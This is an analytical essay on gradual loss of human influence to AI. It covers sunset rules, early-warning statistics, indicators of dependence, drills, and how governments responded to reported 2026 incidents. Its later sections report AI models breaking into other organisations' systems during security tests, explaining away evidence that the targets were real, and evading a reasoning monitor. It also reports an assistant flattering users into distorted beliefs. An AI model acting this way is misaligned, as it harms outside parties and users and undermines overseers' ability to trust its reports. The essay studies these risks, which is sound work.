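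Early measures against disempowerment vary greatly in how easy they are to undo. A network of inspectors and monitoring equipment for the world's data centres would be expensive to build and of little use for anything else. A rule that a company must wait some weeks before using a new model for research costs little to set up, and a regulator can end it overnight. Collingridge's advice to prefer choices with low fixed costs suggests starting with measures like the waiting period. But inspectors may take years to train, so a government that delays funding them could need them before they are ready.

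### What has happened to early rules

In the models, a restriction ends when the evidence no longer supports it. Early AI rules have not worked that way so far. Kolt and colleagues compared how four of them can change. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required AI developers to report to the government, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is hard to amend, although it lets officials update certain provisions and fill in details through standards and a code of practice. China called its 2023 rules on generative AI "interim", and a voluntary American framework is presented as a "living document". None of the four specifies what information should lead to a change.

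The American order was easy to undo because a president could cancel it alone, and the next president did. The European law has proved less rigid than it looked. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the law's requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, because the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready. The requirements had not yet taken effect, and few companies had rebuilt their products around them.

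Governments have sometimes relaxed early rules because they learned more about the risks. In 1974, leading biologists called for a halt to some experiments that combine DNA from different organisms, and in 1976 the US National Institutes of Health issued strict guidelines for such work. From 1979 it loosened them in stages, as experience suggested the dangers were smaller than feared. The agency could do this without a new law, and it regularly consulted the scientists who wanted looser rules.

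Other early rules lasted much longer. In 1865, the British Parliament required someone carrying a red flag to walk ahead of every self-propelled road vehicle, and limited the vehicles to four miles an hour. Parliament dropped the flag in 1878 but kept the walking requirement until 1896, when a new law exempted light vehicles. For most of those 31 years, hardly anyone in Britain owned such a vehicle, so hardly anyone had a strong reason to press for repeal. The law itself may have helped keep ownership low.

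The US Communications Decency Act of 1996 made it a crime to send indecent material to minors over the internet, and the Supreme Court struck that part down the following year. Another part, known as Section 230, protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. Its main protection was still in place when it turned 30 in February 2026, and by then some of the world's largest companies had built their businesses on it.

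Legislators usually keep a rule temporary with a sunset clause, which ends a law on a fixed date unless they renew it. The US Congress banned many semi-automatic weapons for ten years in 1994, for example, and let the ban lapse in 2004. But a sunset clause failed to keep the ban on taxing internet access temporary. Congress passed that ban for three years in 1998, while the industry was young, then kept extending it and made it permanent in 2016. A sunset clause requires those who want to keep a law to win its renewal, which a growing industry can easily do.

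These cases are well known and leave out rules that lapsed unnoticed, so they can't show how often early rules become hard to undo. They do suggest that how easily a rule can be undone depends less on its age than on who gains from it. Powerful groups tend to defend favours to a new industry and oppose limits on one that is growing anyway. Most proposed safeguards against disempowerment are limits of this kind, so they are more likely to disappear too soon than to last too long. The exception is a restriction so strict that the industry never develops, as with the red flag, because then nobody has much to gain from lifting it.

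For the same reason, late interventions may be the easiest to undo. The United States banned alcohol in 1920, when drinking was deeply entrenched. It wrote the ban into its constitution, the hardest kind of law to repeal, yet repealed it in 1933. If a government ordered its welfare offices to stop using AI after eight years of dependence, claimants waiting for their money would demand a reversal within weeks. An early rule is cheaper to reverse because people have invested less in complying with it, but there may be less pressure to reverse it.

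Legislators could tie a rule's end to evidence instead of a date. For example, a law requiring welfare offices to keep some caseworkers might lapse only if an independent test showed that an office could replace its AI system by other means within a month. That would make the law easier to end when there was a good reason and harder otherwise, provided the AI suppliers had no say in the test.

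## Can a turning point be recognised before it passes?

Safeguards that end when the evidence changes, and plans to wait until a turning point is near, both depend on evidence that somebody can collect. Ecologists and climate scientists have spent more than twenty years looking for early warning signals, which are measurable changes that tend to come before a tipping point. Their methods have worked in a few lakes, but human influence is much harder to measure than the condition of a lake, and researchers have so far measured only parts of it.

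### Slower recovery as a warning

The best-known signal is critical slowing down. Near a tipping point, a system takes longer to return to its stable state after a small shock because the forces that restore it have weakened. In the tipping equation for human influence, the recovery rate falls from 2 when support is 0 to 0.19 when support is −0.38, just before the high state disappears.

Researchers seldom see a system recover from a single shock in isolation, so they usually infer the recovery rate from fluctuations in a series of measurements, where many small shocks overlap. Suppose a welfare office's backlog of claims varies around a normal level, and any deviation from that level shrinks at a rate of k per month. The correlation between one month's backlog and the next is then e^(−k). If the shocks stay equally strong, the variance (the average squared distance from the normal level)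 is proportional to 1/k.

| | k = 0.5 | k = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Time for half of a disturbance to fade | 1.4 months | 6.9 months |
| Month-to-month correlation | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Variance, relative to the first case | 1 | 5 |

The correlation rises because more of last month's disturbance remains this month, and the variance rises because new disturbances arrive before old ones have faded. According to *Climate tipping as a noisy bifurcation* (2010), the correlation should reach 1 at the tipping point, so researchers can try to estimate the date by extending the trend. They can test the method on ancient climate shifts by using only the geological record from before each shift.

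The method needs a lot of data. With two years of monthly figures, the margin of error on a correlation of 0.61 is about 0.3 either way, so the welfare office could not be confident that a rise to 0.90 was real. Ten years of monthly figures before the change and ten after would be enough. Annual figures are nearly useless, because the same slowdown would raise the year-to-year correlation from about 0 to 0.30, and it would take more than forty years of data to tell that rise from chance.

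### Two experiments in lakes

In 2008 Stephen Carpenter, Michael Pace and colleagues began adding largemouth bass, a predator, to a small American lake full of smaller fish, and monitored a neighbouring lake for comparison. Over about three years the bass took over the food web. As the lake approached the critical point, the variance of the measurements and the correlation between successive ones both rose, according to *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, a 2026 review. These signals appeared more than a year before the change was complete.

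In a later experiment, published in 2017, Pace, Carpenter and colleagues used the signals to prevent a change. They gradually added nutrients, which encourage algae, to one lake and stopped when the signals crossed preset limits. The algae soon declined. Another lake, where they kept adding nutrients, developed a large bloom.

These are real successes, but the researchers had advantages that nobody monitoring human influence would have. They knew what change to expect because they were causing it. They could compare the lake with an undisturbed one next door, but there is no undisturbed society to compare with one that is adopting AI. They could also frequently measure the right things and stop the pressure whenever they liked.

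The review also describes flickering, in which a system switches back and forth before it settles into a new state. Sediment from one lake indicated that its water had alternated between clear and cloudy for years before it stayed cloudy. The equivalent for AI might be an office that repeatedly switches from an AI system to human caseworkers after a failure, then back again. These switches would be easy to record, though nobody seems to have looked for them.

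### False alarms and missed warnings

Early warning signals have performed poorly outside experiments. *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* (O'Brien, Deb and colleagues, 2023) tested them on plankton records from lakes around the world. Few of the abrupt changes were the kind of transition the theory describes, and most of the signals predicted change no better than chance.

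Hastings and colleagues report a similar difficulty across ecology. An extensive analysis of field data rarely detected threshold responses to small changes in conditions, and few ecosystems have long, high-quality records. Ecosystems also vary and adapt, which may let them change gradually instead of tipping. The same could be true of societies, since people adapt too. Machine learning can detect tipping points in artificial data, but *AI for a Planet Under Pressure* (2025) notes that researchers have barely tested it on real data.

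Rising variance can be a false alarm, because variance also grows when the shocks get bigger. Shocks about 2.2 times as large would produce the fivefold increase in the table with no loss of resilience. And if few systems are near a tipping point, most alarms will be false even with a good signal. Suppose a government monitors 100 public services, of which 5 are approaching a tipping point. A signal that catches 80 percent of the real cases and wrongly flags 10 percent of the others would flag 4 services in danger and 9 or 10 that were fine.

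A system can also tip without slowing down first. The slowing appears when worsening conditions gradually weaken a stable state until it vanishes. But a large random shock can knock a system out of a stable state that has not weakened. Conditions can also change too fast for a system that would have survived the same change at a slower pace. *Predicting tipping points* (2026) sets out these mechanisms and questions whether climate forecasts are right to assume gradual weakening. The speed of change seems especially relevant to AI. A ministry might retrain its staff successfully if AI took over their work in twenty years, but lose them if it took three. The day-to-day fluctuations in its work might not reveal this beforehand.

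Even a genuine warning signal may not give a useful date for a turning point. In 2023 Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen used sea surface temperatures to estimate that the Atlantic's main system of currents would collapse around the middle of this century, with a 95 percent range of 2025 to 2095. *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times* (Ben-Yami and colleagues, 2024) argued that such dates depend too heavily on the model's assumptions and on how researchers fill gaps in old measurements. Its own extrapolations for the same currents gave dates from 2050 to 8065. Climate scientists have well over a century of temperature records and a good understanding of the physics. A date for a tipping point in human influence would deserve much less trust, because it would rest on shorter records and weaker theory.

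### Why an inflection point is hard to forecast

An inflection point looks easier to forecast, because finding one requires only the trend and not the mechanism. Unfortunately, the early part of an S-shaped curve says very little about where the curve will level off. Suppose something grows at a rate of

g × (1 − x/K)

where x is its current level, K is its ceiling and g is its growth rate at the very start. Growth is fastest at half the ceiling. The table compares a ceiling of 100 with a ceiling of 1,000, with g at 50 percent a year.

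| Level reached | Growth rate if the ceiling is 100 | Growth rate if the ceiling is 1,000 | Relative difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 47.5% | 49.75% | 4.5% |
| 10 | 45% | 49.5% | 9% |
| 20 | 40% | 49% | 18% |
| 50 | 25% | 47.5% | 47% |

At a level of 5, a forecaster would have to measure growth to within about two percentage points to tell the curves apart. The lower curve will reach its inflection point in about six years, at a level of 50, and the higher one in about eleven, at a level of 500. The difference is fairly clear by the time the level is 20, but the lower curve is then less than three years from its inflection point.

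The loss of human influence can't exceed 100 percent, but it could stop well short of that, and its early speed is a poor guide to where it will end. When people have lost 1 percent of their influence, a decline that will end at 20 percent and one that will end at 100 percent differ in relative speed by only 4 percent. The estimate that AI has roughly doubled the pace of model improvement is ambiguous for the same reason.

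Epidemiologists have the most practice at forecasting turning points. *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak* found in retrospect that their standard curve could not have identified three turning points in Toronto's 2003 outbreak of SARS, a severe respiratory disease, until 10, 5 and 7 days after they happened. The estimated size of the second wave also changed near its turning point, from 223 cases with data up to 25 May to 271 with data up to 29 May, before settling at about 249 in early June. *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation* reports a similar pattern for the Zika virus in Brazil, where estimates of the final size became stable only once the data extended slightly past the turning point.

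A turning point can sometimes be forecast. On 10 April 2022, researchers correctly forecast that new infections in Shanghai's Covid-19 outbreak would peak on 13 April, according to *Mathematical appraisal of SARS-CoV-2 Omicron epidemic outbreak in unprecedented Shanghai lockdown*. Three days' notice is useful to a hospital but would be of little use to a legislature. Chance also limits forecasts. *Limits to Forecasting Precision for Outbreaks of Directly Transmitted Diseases* shows that unless control measures are extremely effective, the final size of an outbreak can be very uncertain even when the speed of spread is known exactly.

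Human influence is harder to track than an epidemic, because epidemiologists have daily counts of a well-defined event. Even a perfect forecast of the inflection point might not help people keep their influence, because the point of no return can come years earlier.

### Proposed indicators of human influence

Even if nobody can forecast the date, people could still watch for signs that human influence is declining. Kulveit and colleagues propose such indicators for each of the three systems they study.

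| System | Proposed indicators |
|---|---|
| Economy | Labour's share of output; AI's share, counted separately from labour and capital; the fraction of major company decisions made mainly by AI; the amount AI systems spend without supervision; how wealth is divided between industries that rely on AI and those that rely on people |
| Culture | The proportion of widely consumed content made mainly by people; how common and how deep relationships between people and AI are; changes in how culture passes from person to person; how well AI can persuade people, move them or invent ideologies |
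| Politics | The complexity of legislation, as a sign of whether people can understand it; AI's role in courts, policymaking and security forces; how well traditional democratic procedures still affect outcomes |

They would also track AI's role in activities such as lobbying, which turn power in one system into power in another, and look for early signs of harmful feedback.

Statistical agencies already publish labour's share, but most of the other indicators would need new data and some awkward definitions. If a manager approves whatever an AI system recommends, a survey might still count the decision as human. If a novelist heavily edits an AI draft, it is unclear who wrote the book. An indicator can also improve while people lose influence. For instance, AI might draft shorter, clearer laws that legislators then stop reading.

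Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that many of these systems have no outside standard for measuring how well they serve people. They also say that how to distinguish AI that helps people do more from AI that displaces their influence is an open question. Until researchers can answer it, a rise in AI's share of decisions could be a sign of either.

### How prosperity can mask a loss

Most governments judge an economy by growth, incomes and employment, which can all look healthy during relative disempowerment. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and workers receive 60 of them. It then grows by 6 percent a year for twenty years, to about 321 units, while labour's share falls to 25 percent. Workers now receive about 80 units, a third more than before, but the share of the economy that depends on their work and spending has fallen by more than half.

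A milder version may already be visible in American offices. Finance, insurance, information, and professional and business services account for over 40 percent of US output. The Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026) points out that these industries have continued to grow but have been losing jobs since late 2022. The causes include corrections to overhiring during the pandemic as well as automation. Output figures alone would not have revealed the change in employment.

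Prosperity can also make people less likely to complain. In the twenty-year example, a worker whose pay has risen has no obvious grievance and may not notice that her employer no longer needs her. Indicators of relative loss therefore have to measure people's share of the whole, rather than whether they have more than before.

### Conversations with an AI assistant

The most direct evidence on individuals comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. AI models read and rated the conversations to protect privacy. On a test set, over 95 percent of the main model's ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale.

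Sharma and colleagues consider people disempowered in a situation if their beliefs about it are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. A person's real values are seldom clear from a transcript, so the researchers mostly rated the potential for disempowerment. They also looked for signs that it had happened, such as a user regretting having sent a message that Claude wrote.

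| What the conversations contained | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort the user's beliefs | 0.076% |
| Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| Signs that a user was severely vulnerable | about 0.3% |
| Moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms, in conversations about relationships and lifestyle | about 8% |
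| The same, in conversations about software development | under 1% |

Severe cases are rare, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. In the worst of these cases, Claude confirmed users' theories that they were targets of organised surveillance. The potential for harm came more often from Claude agreeing too readily with what users already thought than from Claude inventing facts, which it seldom did.

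The researchers studied the trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10 percent. It rose even within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards those topics can't fully explain the rise.

The rise may still be partly due to a change in which conversations people rate. For example, 1,000 rated conversations might include 500 complaints about plain mistakes and, separately, 20 risky conversations. If better models cut the complaints to 200, the risky share would rise from 2 percent to almost 3 percent, even though the risky conversations were the same. Sharma and colleagues mention this possibility, and also that users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. They don't attribute the trend to any one cause.

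Users rated risky conversations more favourably than average. They also did so when they had adopted a distorted belief, but not when they had acted against their own values, often because those users expressed regret. A company that relied on customer satisfaction to detect such harm would therefore tend to miss it, and might make it worse by training its models on the ratings.

The study covers one company's product and analyses each conversation separately, so it can't follow a person who gradually hands over more decisions. Disempowerment, as the study defines it, also differs from a loss of human influence. In this sense, a prisoner can be empowered if he understands his situation and acts on his own values, even though he can change very little. Likewise, people could understand their situation and keep authentic values while AI took over the ministries and companies around them. Sharma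 and colleagues suggest one connection between the two. Teams of people and AI may outcompete people who work alone, and if the people in those teams defer too much to the AI, important work will reflect human values less and less.

### Missing jobs

*Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, published by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US in November 2026, reports that the United States had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if employment had continued on its 2005–2019 trend. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. Irwin and Brown (2026) report in *1m+ missing jobs* that companies had stopped hiring but had mostly not dismissed existing staff.

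This makes a turning point harder to recognise, because people who never get a job are harder to notice than people who lose one. No factory closes, and a graduate who takes other work may never know that an office job would once have been available. It also matters for dependence on AI, because the junior staff who aren't hired today would have become the experienced staff who could take work back from it. In industries that use AI widely, the share of job postings aimed at beginners was 3 to 8 percent below its recent average in the year to June 2026. Across the broader economy, it had hardly changed.

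The figure of 1.5 million depends on what employment would have been without AI, which nobody can observe. If the underlying growth rate since 2019 had been about two thirds of a percentage point lower each year, there would be no gap. The researchers mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as other possible causes. Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn't keeping up with jobs* warns that new kinds of work may also be missing from the count. The difference between industries that use AI heavily and the rest is better evidence that AI plays a part, though those industries may differ in other ways.

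### Labour's share of income

American workers' pay and benefits fell to 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026. This puts 2026 on course to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half, according to Commerce Department figures in Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). Corporate profits took a record share, according to the International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026).

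The Bureau of Labor Statistics uses a different measure in *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. This measure covers businesses outside farming, with records going back to 1947. Neither figure is directly comparable with the stable share of around 60 percent that Kulveit and colleagues cite, because each counts different kinds of income and output.

The record low is weak evidence that the decline Kulveit and colleagues fear has begun, because most of the fall came long before companies used generative AI. The bureau's measure was about 65 percent in the early 1950s, according to Hiring Lab, the research arm of the jobs website Indeed. The news site GDN Online lists weaker unions and globalisation among the causes of the fall.

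Recent changes in the share are also close in size to the revisions. Fortune (2026) reported a record low share of 53.8 percent for the third quarter of 2025. Hiring Lab later described 54.1 percent, for the first quarter of 2026, as the lowest ever, which implies that the bureau had raised the earlier figure by at least 0.3 points. By the time the bureau published the second quarter's figure, it had revised the first quarter's down to 53.7 percent. Anyone looking for a turning point in a one-point change would be relying on figures that revisions may shift by nearly half as much.

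Even an exact figure for labour's share would leave out much of what matters. The share can fall because a few companies make exceptional profits, without anybody having handed a decision to AI. It can also stay level while people lose influence, if employers keep paying staff to approve decisions they don't understand. And it doesn't show who owns the capital that receives the rest, or whether workers could win their share back. I would treat a rapid fall across many countries over several years as a serious warning about bargaining power, and a record low in one country as weaker evidence.

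### Drills as a test of dependence

All these indicators measure things that tend to accompany dependence. People can measure dependence directly by running a drill, in which they take the function back from AI for a while and see what difficulties this causes.

Two welfare offices that each let AI decide 90 percent of their claims would score the same on any indicator of delegation. But one might have a rota that keeps eight caseworkers in practice, while the other has a few managers who have never assessed a claim. If both switched off the system for two weeks, the first would have a backlog, but the second would have a crisis because its managers have no experience of assessing claims.

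Accidents sometimes test how well organisations cope without the systems they rely on. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers. Some airline passengers in India flew with handwritten boarding passes, while Delta, an American airline, cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. All these airlines used computers every day, and ordinary figures on computer use would not have shown how differently they would cope.

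A drill also avoids the main difficulty with critical slowing down, which is that researchers who monitor a system from outside have to infer its recovery rate from years of overlapping fluctuations. An office that runs a drill causes a single large shock at a known time and can watch the recovery. Suppose that in each drill the staff handle 60 percent of the normal number of claims on the first day without AI. In the first year they reach 90 percent after three days, and in the third year after eight. The gap shrinks from 40 points to 10 both times, but the exponential rate of recovery falls from 0.46 a day to 0.17, a clear decline from just two short tests. This would not prove that a tipping point was coming, but the office would know that it was becoming more dependent on AI.

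Self-reports are a poor substitute for drills in which people work without AI. Sharma and colleagues rated users' reliance on Claude, from functioning normally without it to being unable to get through the day, but they had to judge this from what users wrote while using it. In the Turkish mathematics experiment, the students who learned less didn't think they had. Researchers detected the fall in Polish endoscopists' unaided performance only because the doctors still did some examinations without AI, which in effect served as a drill.

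A failed drill does not always indicate a loss of influence. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who uses satellite navigation and can no longer find their way by the stars. This hardly matters for most people, but the US Naval Academy resumed teaching celestial navigation in 2015, after dropping it in the late 1990s, partly because an enemy could interfere with satellite signals. Drills are most useful for skills that people would need to check, correct or refuse an AI system.

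A badly designed drill can mislead as much as a bad indicator. If managers know the date, they can clear the backlog beforehand and bring caseworkers out of retirement. A two-day drill might succeed only because everyone works late, which nobody could keep up for a year. Staff may handle enough claims but decide more of them wrongly, so the office would have to check accuracy as well as speed. It should also decide in advance what counts as failure, as Pace and colleagues did with their lake. Some claimants will wait longer for money they need during a drill, so a small office could start with a tenth of its claims and leave out the most urgent.

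The hardest thing to test is whether many organisations could manage without AI at the same time. One office can get through a drill without AI by borrowing caseworkers from the next town, but if a fault disabled the same AI system in every office, none would have caseworkers to spare. A government could run a drill across a whole region, but it could not switch off AI throughout an economy for a fortnight as a test.

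Bargaining power is also difficult to test without using it. A one-day warning strike probably comes closest. If dockworkers strike for a day and the port still moves 80 percent of its usual cargo, they learn roughly how much a longer strike would achieve, but the port's owners learn it too.

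## Would a warning bring action in time?

Suppose a welfare office's last experienced caseworkers will retire in two years, and a drill shows that the office can't decide claims without AI. The managers take two months to accept the result and eight more to get money for new staff, and the old caseworkers then need eighteen months to train them. That is 28 months, so the warning came four months too late, although it was accurate and nobody ignored it. Any warning, including the early warning signals that ecologists look for, helps only if it leaves people enough time to notice it, decide what to do and act.

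### How long governments take

The European Union took more than five years to gain legal powers over the most capable AI models. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, with no specific rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and legislators added such rules during the negotiations. The Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate these models, restrict their sale and fine their developers.

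Suppose a government began drafting a law when AI fully automated coding, and took as long as the EU did. The AI Futures Project estimates that AI would then take 18 months to outperform top experts. If so, the law would come almost four years after AI reached that point.

Using an existing power is quicker but can still take years. Under the Digital Services Act, an EU law for online platforms, the Commission opened formal proceedings against the social network X in December 2023 and issued its first fine in December 2025. If an AI Act investigation opened in December 2026 and also took two years, it would end several months after Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding.

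The United States moved much faster in 2026. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had to suspend two of its models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials made OpenAI delay the full release of another. The government was reacting to what the models could do and didn't wait for an accident. But it acted with few published rules, and Anthropic's customers soon had the models back.

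### Is there a fire alarm for AI?

In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argued that people who wait for an undeniable sign of danger will wait too long. His argument starts with a 1968 experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. When students were alone, 75 percent reported the smoke. When they sat with two actors who ignored it, 10 percent did. In five of eight groups of three real students, nobody reported it. If the students had decided independently, at least one should have reported the smoke in about 98 percent of groups.

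Yudkowsky argues that people don't want to look frightened, so they watch one another staying calm and conclude that nothing is wrong. A fire alarm helps because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody feels foolish about leaving. He expected no such alarm for artificial general intelligence, because people could always dispute what a new ability meant and even experts misjudge how close a breakthrough is. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that people wouldn't fly for fifty years, and they flew in 1903.

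Grace (2021), a researcher at the group AI Impacts, accepts that embarrassment makes people less cautious but doubts that fire alarms solve the problem. In a filmed rerun of the experiment, people surrounded by calm actors stayed in the room even though a fire alarm also rang. Grace thinks people usually begin to act on a danger gradually. One person mentions a smell, another goes to look, and concern grows as they compare what they find. Biologists' worries about combining DNA from different organisms spread this way, from a few people to a whole field, with no single event that convinced everybody.

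Grace also points out that people build fire alarms. A university decides in advance that everyone must leave when the bell rings, so a student who leaves is following a rule and doesn't look afraid. On this view, AI may lack an alarm because nobody has built one.

Visible accidents have sometimes done the job. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) lists events that campaigners used to demand new rules, including these:

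| Event | Harm | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Press exposes the Tuskegee study, in which US researchers left men with syphilis untreated (1972) | Significant | National Research Act, 1974 |
| Three Mile Island nuclear accident (1979) | Too small to measure | Stricter regulation; no new US plant began construction for decades |
| Discovery of the ozone hole (1985) | Significant | Montreal Protocol, 1987 |
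| Exxon Valdez oil spill (1989) | Significant | Oil Pollution Act, 1990 |
| Covid-19, which may have come from a laboratory (2019) | Millions of deaths | No significant change in the rules for risky virus research |

The amount of harm a disaster causes is a poor predictor of how people respond to it. The Three Mile Island accident did no measurable harm to people, yet it contributed to the decline of a nuclear industry that was already cancelling plants. Virus research changed little after a pandemic that killed millions.

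The gap of one or two years between event and law is also misleading, because these events sped up the last step of a long process. The Tuskegee study had been running for forty years when the press exposed it. Chemists had warned about the ozone layer in 1974, and governments had signed a framework treaty two months before scientists published the discovery of the hole. The list also can't show how often accidents lead to nothing, because most of the events on it had an effect.

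In *Will there be warning shots?*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) expect an AI accident to be ambiguous, because a system weak enough for people to stop would also be weak enough for them to dismiss. If terrorists used AI to make a biological weapon, AI companies might argue that the world needed better AI to defend itself. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that a small disaster could still set off a strong response if people in government already wanted one. After 11 September 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials had wanted to beforehand.

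*Warning shots for AI existential risk* lists the conditions an event must meet to bring about restrictions. It has to come early enough, make an impression, happen suddenly and surprise people. They also have to blame AI for it and turn against further development as a result, and somebody has to have a policy ready. A pandemic that began with AI's help might not serve as a warning because nobody could trace it to AI. Military AI might not either, because a country that saw how well it worked would want more of it.

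### The break-ins of 2026

Disclosures in the summer of 2026 tested whether a warning would bring action in time. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had entered other companies' systems during a security test. Anthropic disclosed three similar incidents on 30 July and a fourth on 9 September, and Meta and Google confirmed incidents of their own. The incidents were sudden, did limited damage and plainly involved AI.

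| Step | Time taken |
|---|---|
| Anthropic finds its earliest incident, from January | About 7 months |
| Anthropic finds the earliest of its other three, from April | About 3 months |
| Anthropic stops its cybersecurity tests after OpenAI's disclosure | 2 days |
| European Commission prepares to open formal investigations after OpenAI's disclosure | At least 4 months |
| European Union creates the power to investigate | 5 years and 3 months |

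Anthropic could act within days, but only once it knew to look. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic began its search because of OpenAI's disclosure, and that the two affected organisations it had managed to reach hadn't noticed anything. OpenAI was slow to recognise an intrusion by its own models. Nolan reports that Hugging Face, one of the companies the models entered, had contained the intrusion and told the police days before OpenAI connected it with its own test.

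Understanding the incidents took longer still. In July, Anthropic described its own incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. By September, it had concluded that its models had explained away evidence that they were attacking real systems, and had been reckless in pursuing their tasks. It regretted relying so heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. One type of monitor would have missed the most worrying case, because the model's written reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

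Correct warnings can also fail to bring prompt action because people dismiss them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that human reviewers sometimes mistook correct warnings about flawed training tasks for false positives, which left those tasks in use for longer.

EleutherAI's *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?* proposes retesting old models with new tools. If the new tools catch more misbehaviour in a model that hasn't changed, the earlier tests missed some, and current tests of newer models probably do too. Anthropic found the January incident in a similar way, by searching old records that its first search had left out.

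### What changed afterwards

Both companies slowed down briefly. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced on 18 August that the company had paused some training for two weeks. Anthropic suspended its riskier training tasks for several weeks and had resumed most of them by the end of August. In *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026), former OpenAI employee Steven Adler called the pauses a good first step but wanted predictable, verifiable slowdowns across the industry instead of "ad hoc decisions".

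The improvements in monitoring may last longer. OpenAI's new tools are meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour and stop the model if nobody resolves the alert in that time. If they work, they will cut the time to notice an incident from days or months to minutes. They are expensive, however, requiring about 20 percent extra computing according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

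Company leaders also called for a wider slowdown. The AI employees' open letter of 28 July asked only for the tools to slow development, not for an immediate slowdown. The next day, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he had discussed the need to pace development with White House officials, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 12 September, Amodei warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months unless companies spent more time on safeguards, as ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) reports. If he was right, a new law on the European timetable would come more than four years too late.

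Six days later, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they alleged that the leaders' public support for a slowdown was an illegal agreement among competitors. An essay in Lawfare had already argued that uncertainty about antitrust law discourages AI companies from cooperating on safety. Amodei asked the government for a narrow exemption. But most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted in November opposed a formal exemption and preferred guidance from regulators.

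Governments mostly investigated. The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, began an inquiry that summer. CBS News reported in mid-October that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, and Axios reported later that month that it was demanding testimony from Anthropic's executives. The European Commission's AI Office was also questioning both companies by mid-October. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) notes that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers such incidents, because it has an exemption for research. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December that the Commission was still studying the companies' answers and might open formal investigations that month. Fines could reach 3 percent of yearly sales.

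President Trump's position changed several times, so his statements gave companies little indication of which rules they would face in 2027. The Associated Press reported on 14 September that he had called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". On 4 October he announced a task force on superintelligence, and in early November he told reporters that he didn't mind guardrails as long as the country stayed close to China, according to Reuters. Bloomberg quoted him on 19 November telling foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

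None of these responses reduced how much work people hand to AI. The pauses applied to training and testing, so customers could keep using models already on sale. The share of Anthropic's research that AI leads rose sharply between February and November, a period that included the incidents, the pauses and the subpoenas. By November OpenAI was also selling GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to a model whose hacking ability had worried the company in August.

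It is too early to call the response a failure, because the investigations are only months old and could still lead to restrictions. The incidents brought scrutiny quickly, which supports Grace's view that people respond to accumulating evidence. But that scrutiny was about how companies test and contain their models. The subpoenas don't cover whether a welfare office, for example, could still manage without AI.

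### Commitments made in advance

Grace's example of the university suggests making the decision before the crisis, when it is easier and nobody has to look afraid. Holden Karnofsky develops this idea for AI in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A developer promises to have specific safeguards in place if a model reaches a certain dangerous ability, and to delay the model if they aren't. For example, if a model could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, the developer would have to ensure that users couldn't easily get that help. People who disagree about whether the danger will ever arise can still agree on what to do if it does. The developer also gives up nothing until a test shows that the model has the ability.

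Anthropic adopted a policy like this in 2023, promising to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 it withdrew its promise to pause even if competitors didn't, and promised regular public reports on risk instead. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that stopping would help nobody if competitors carried on. Anthropic also argued that tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that no company could achieve the strongest safeguards by itself.

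Chris Painter of the evaluation group METR told TIME that without fixed thresholds, the danger could build up slowly and never set off an alarm. In November, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and its organisers cited the February decision. More than 1,000 people signed it within a week.

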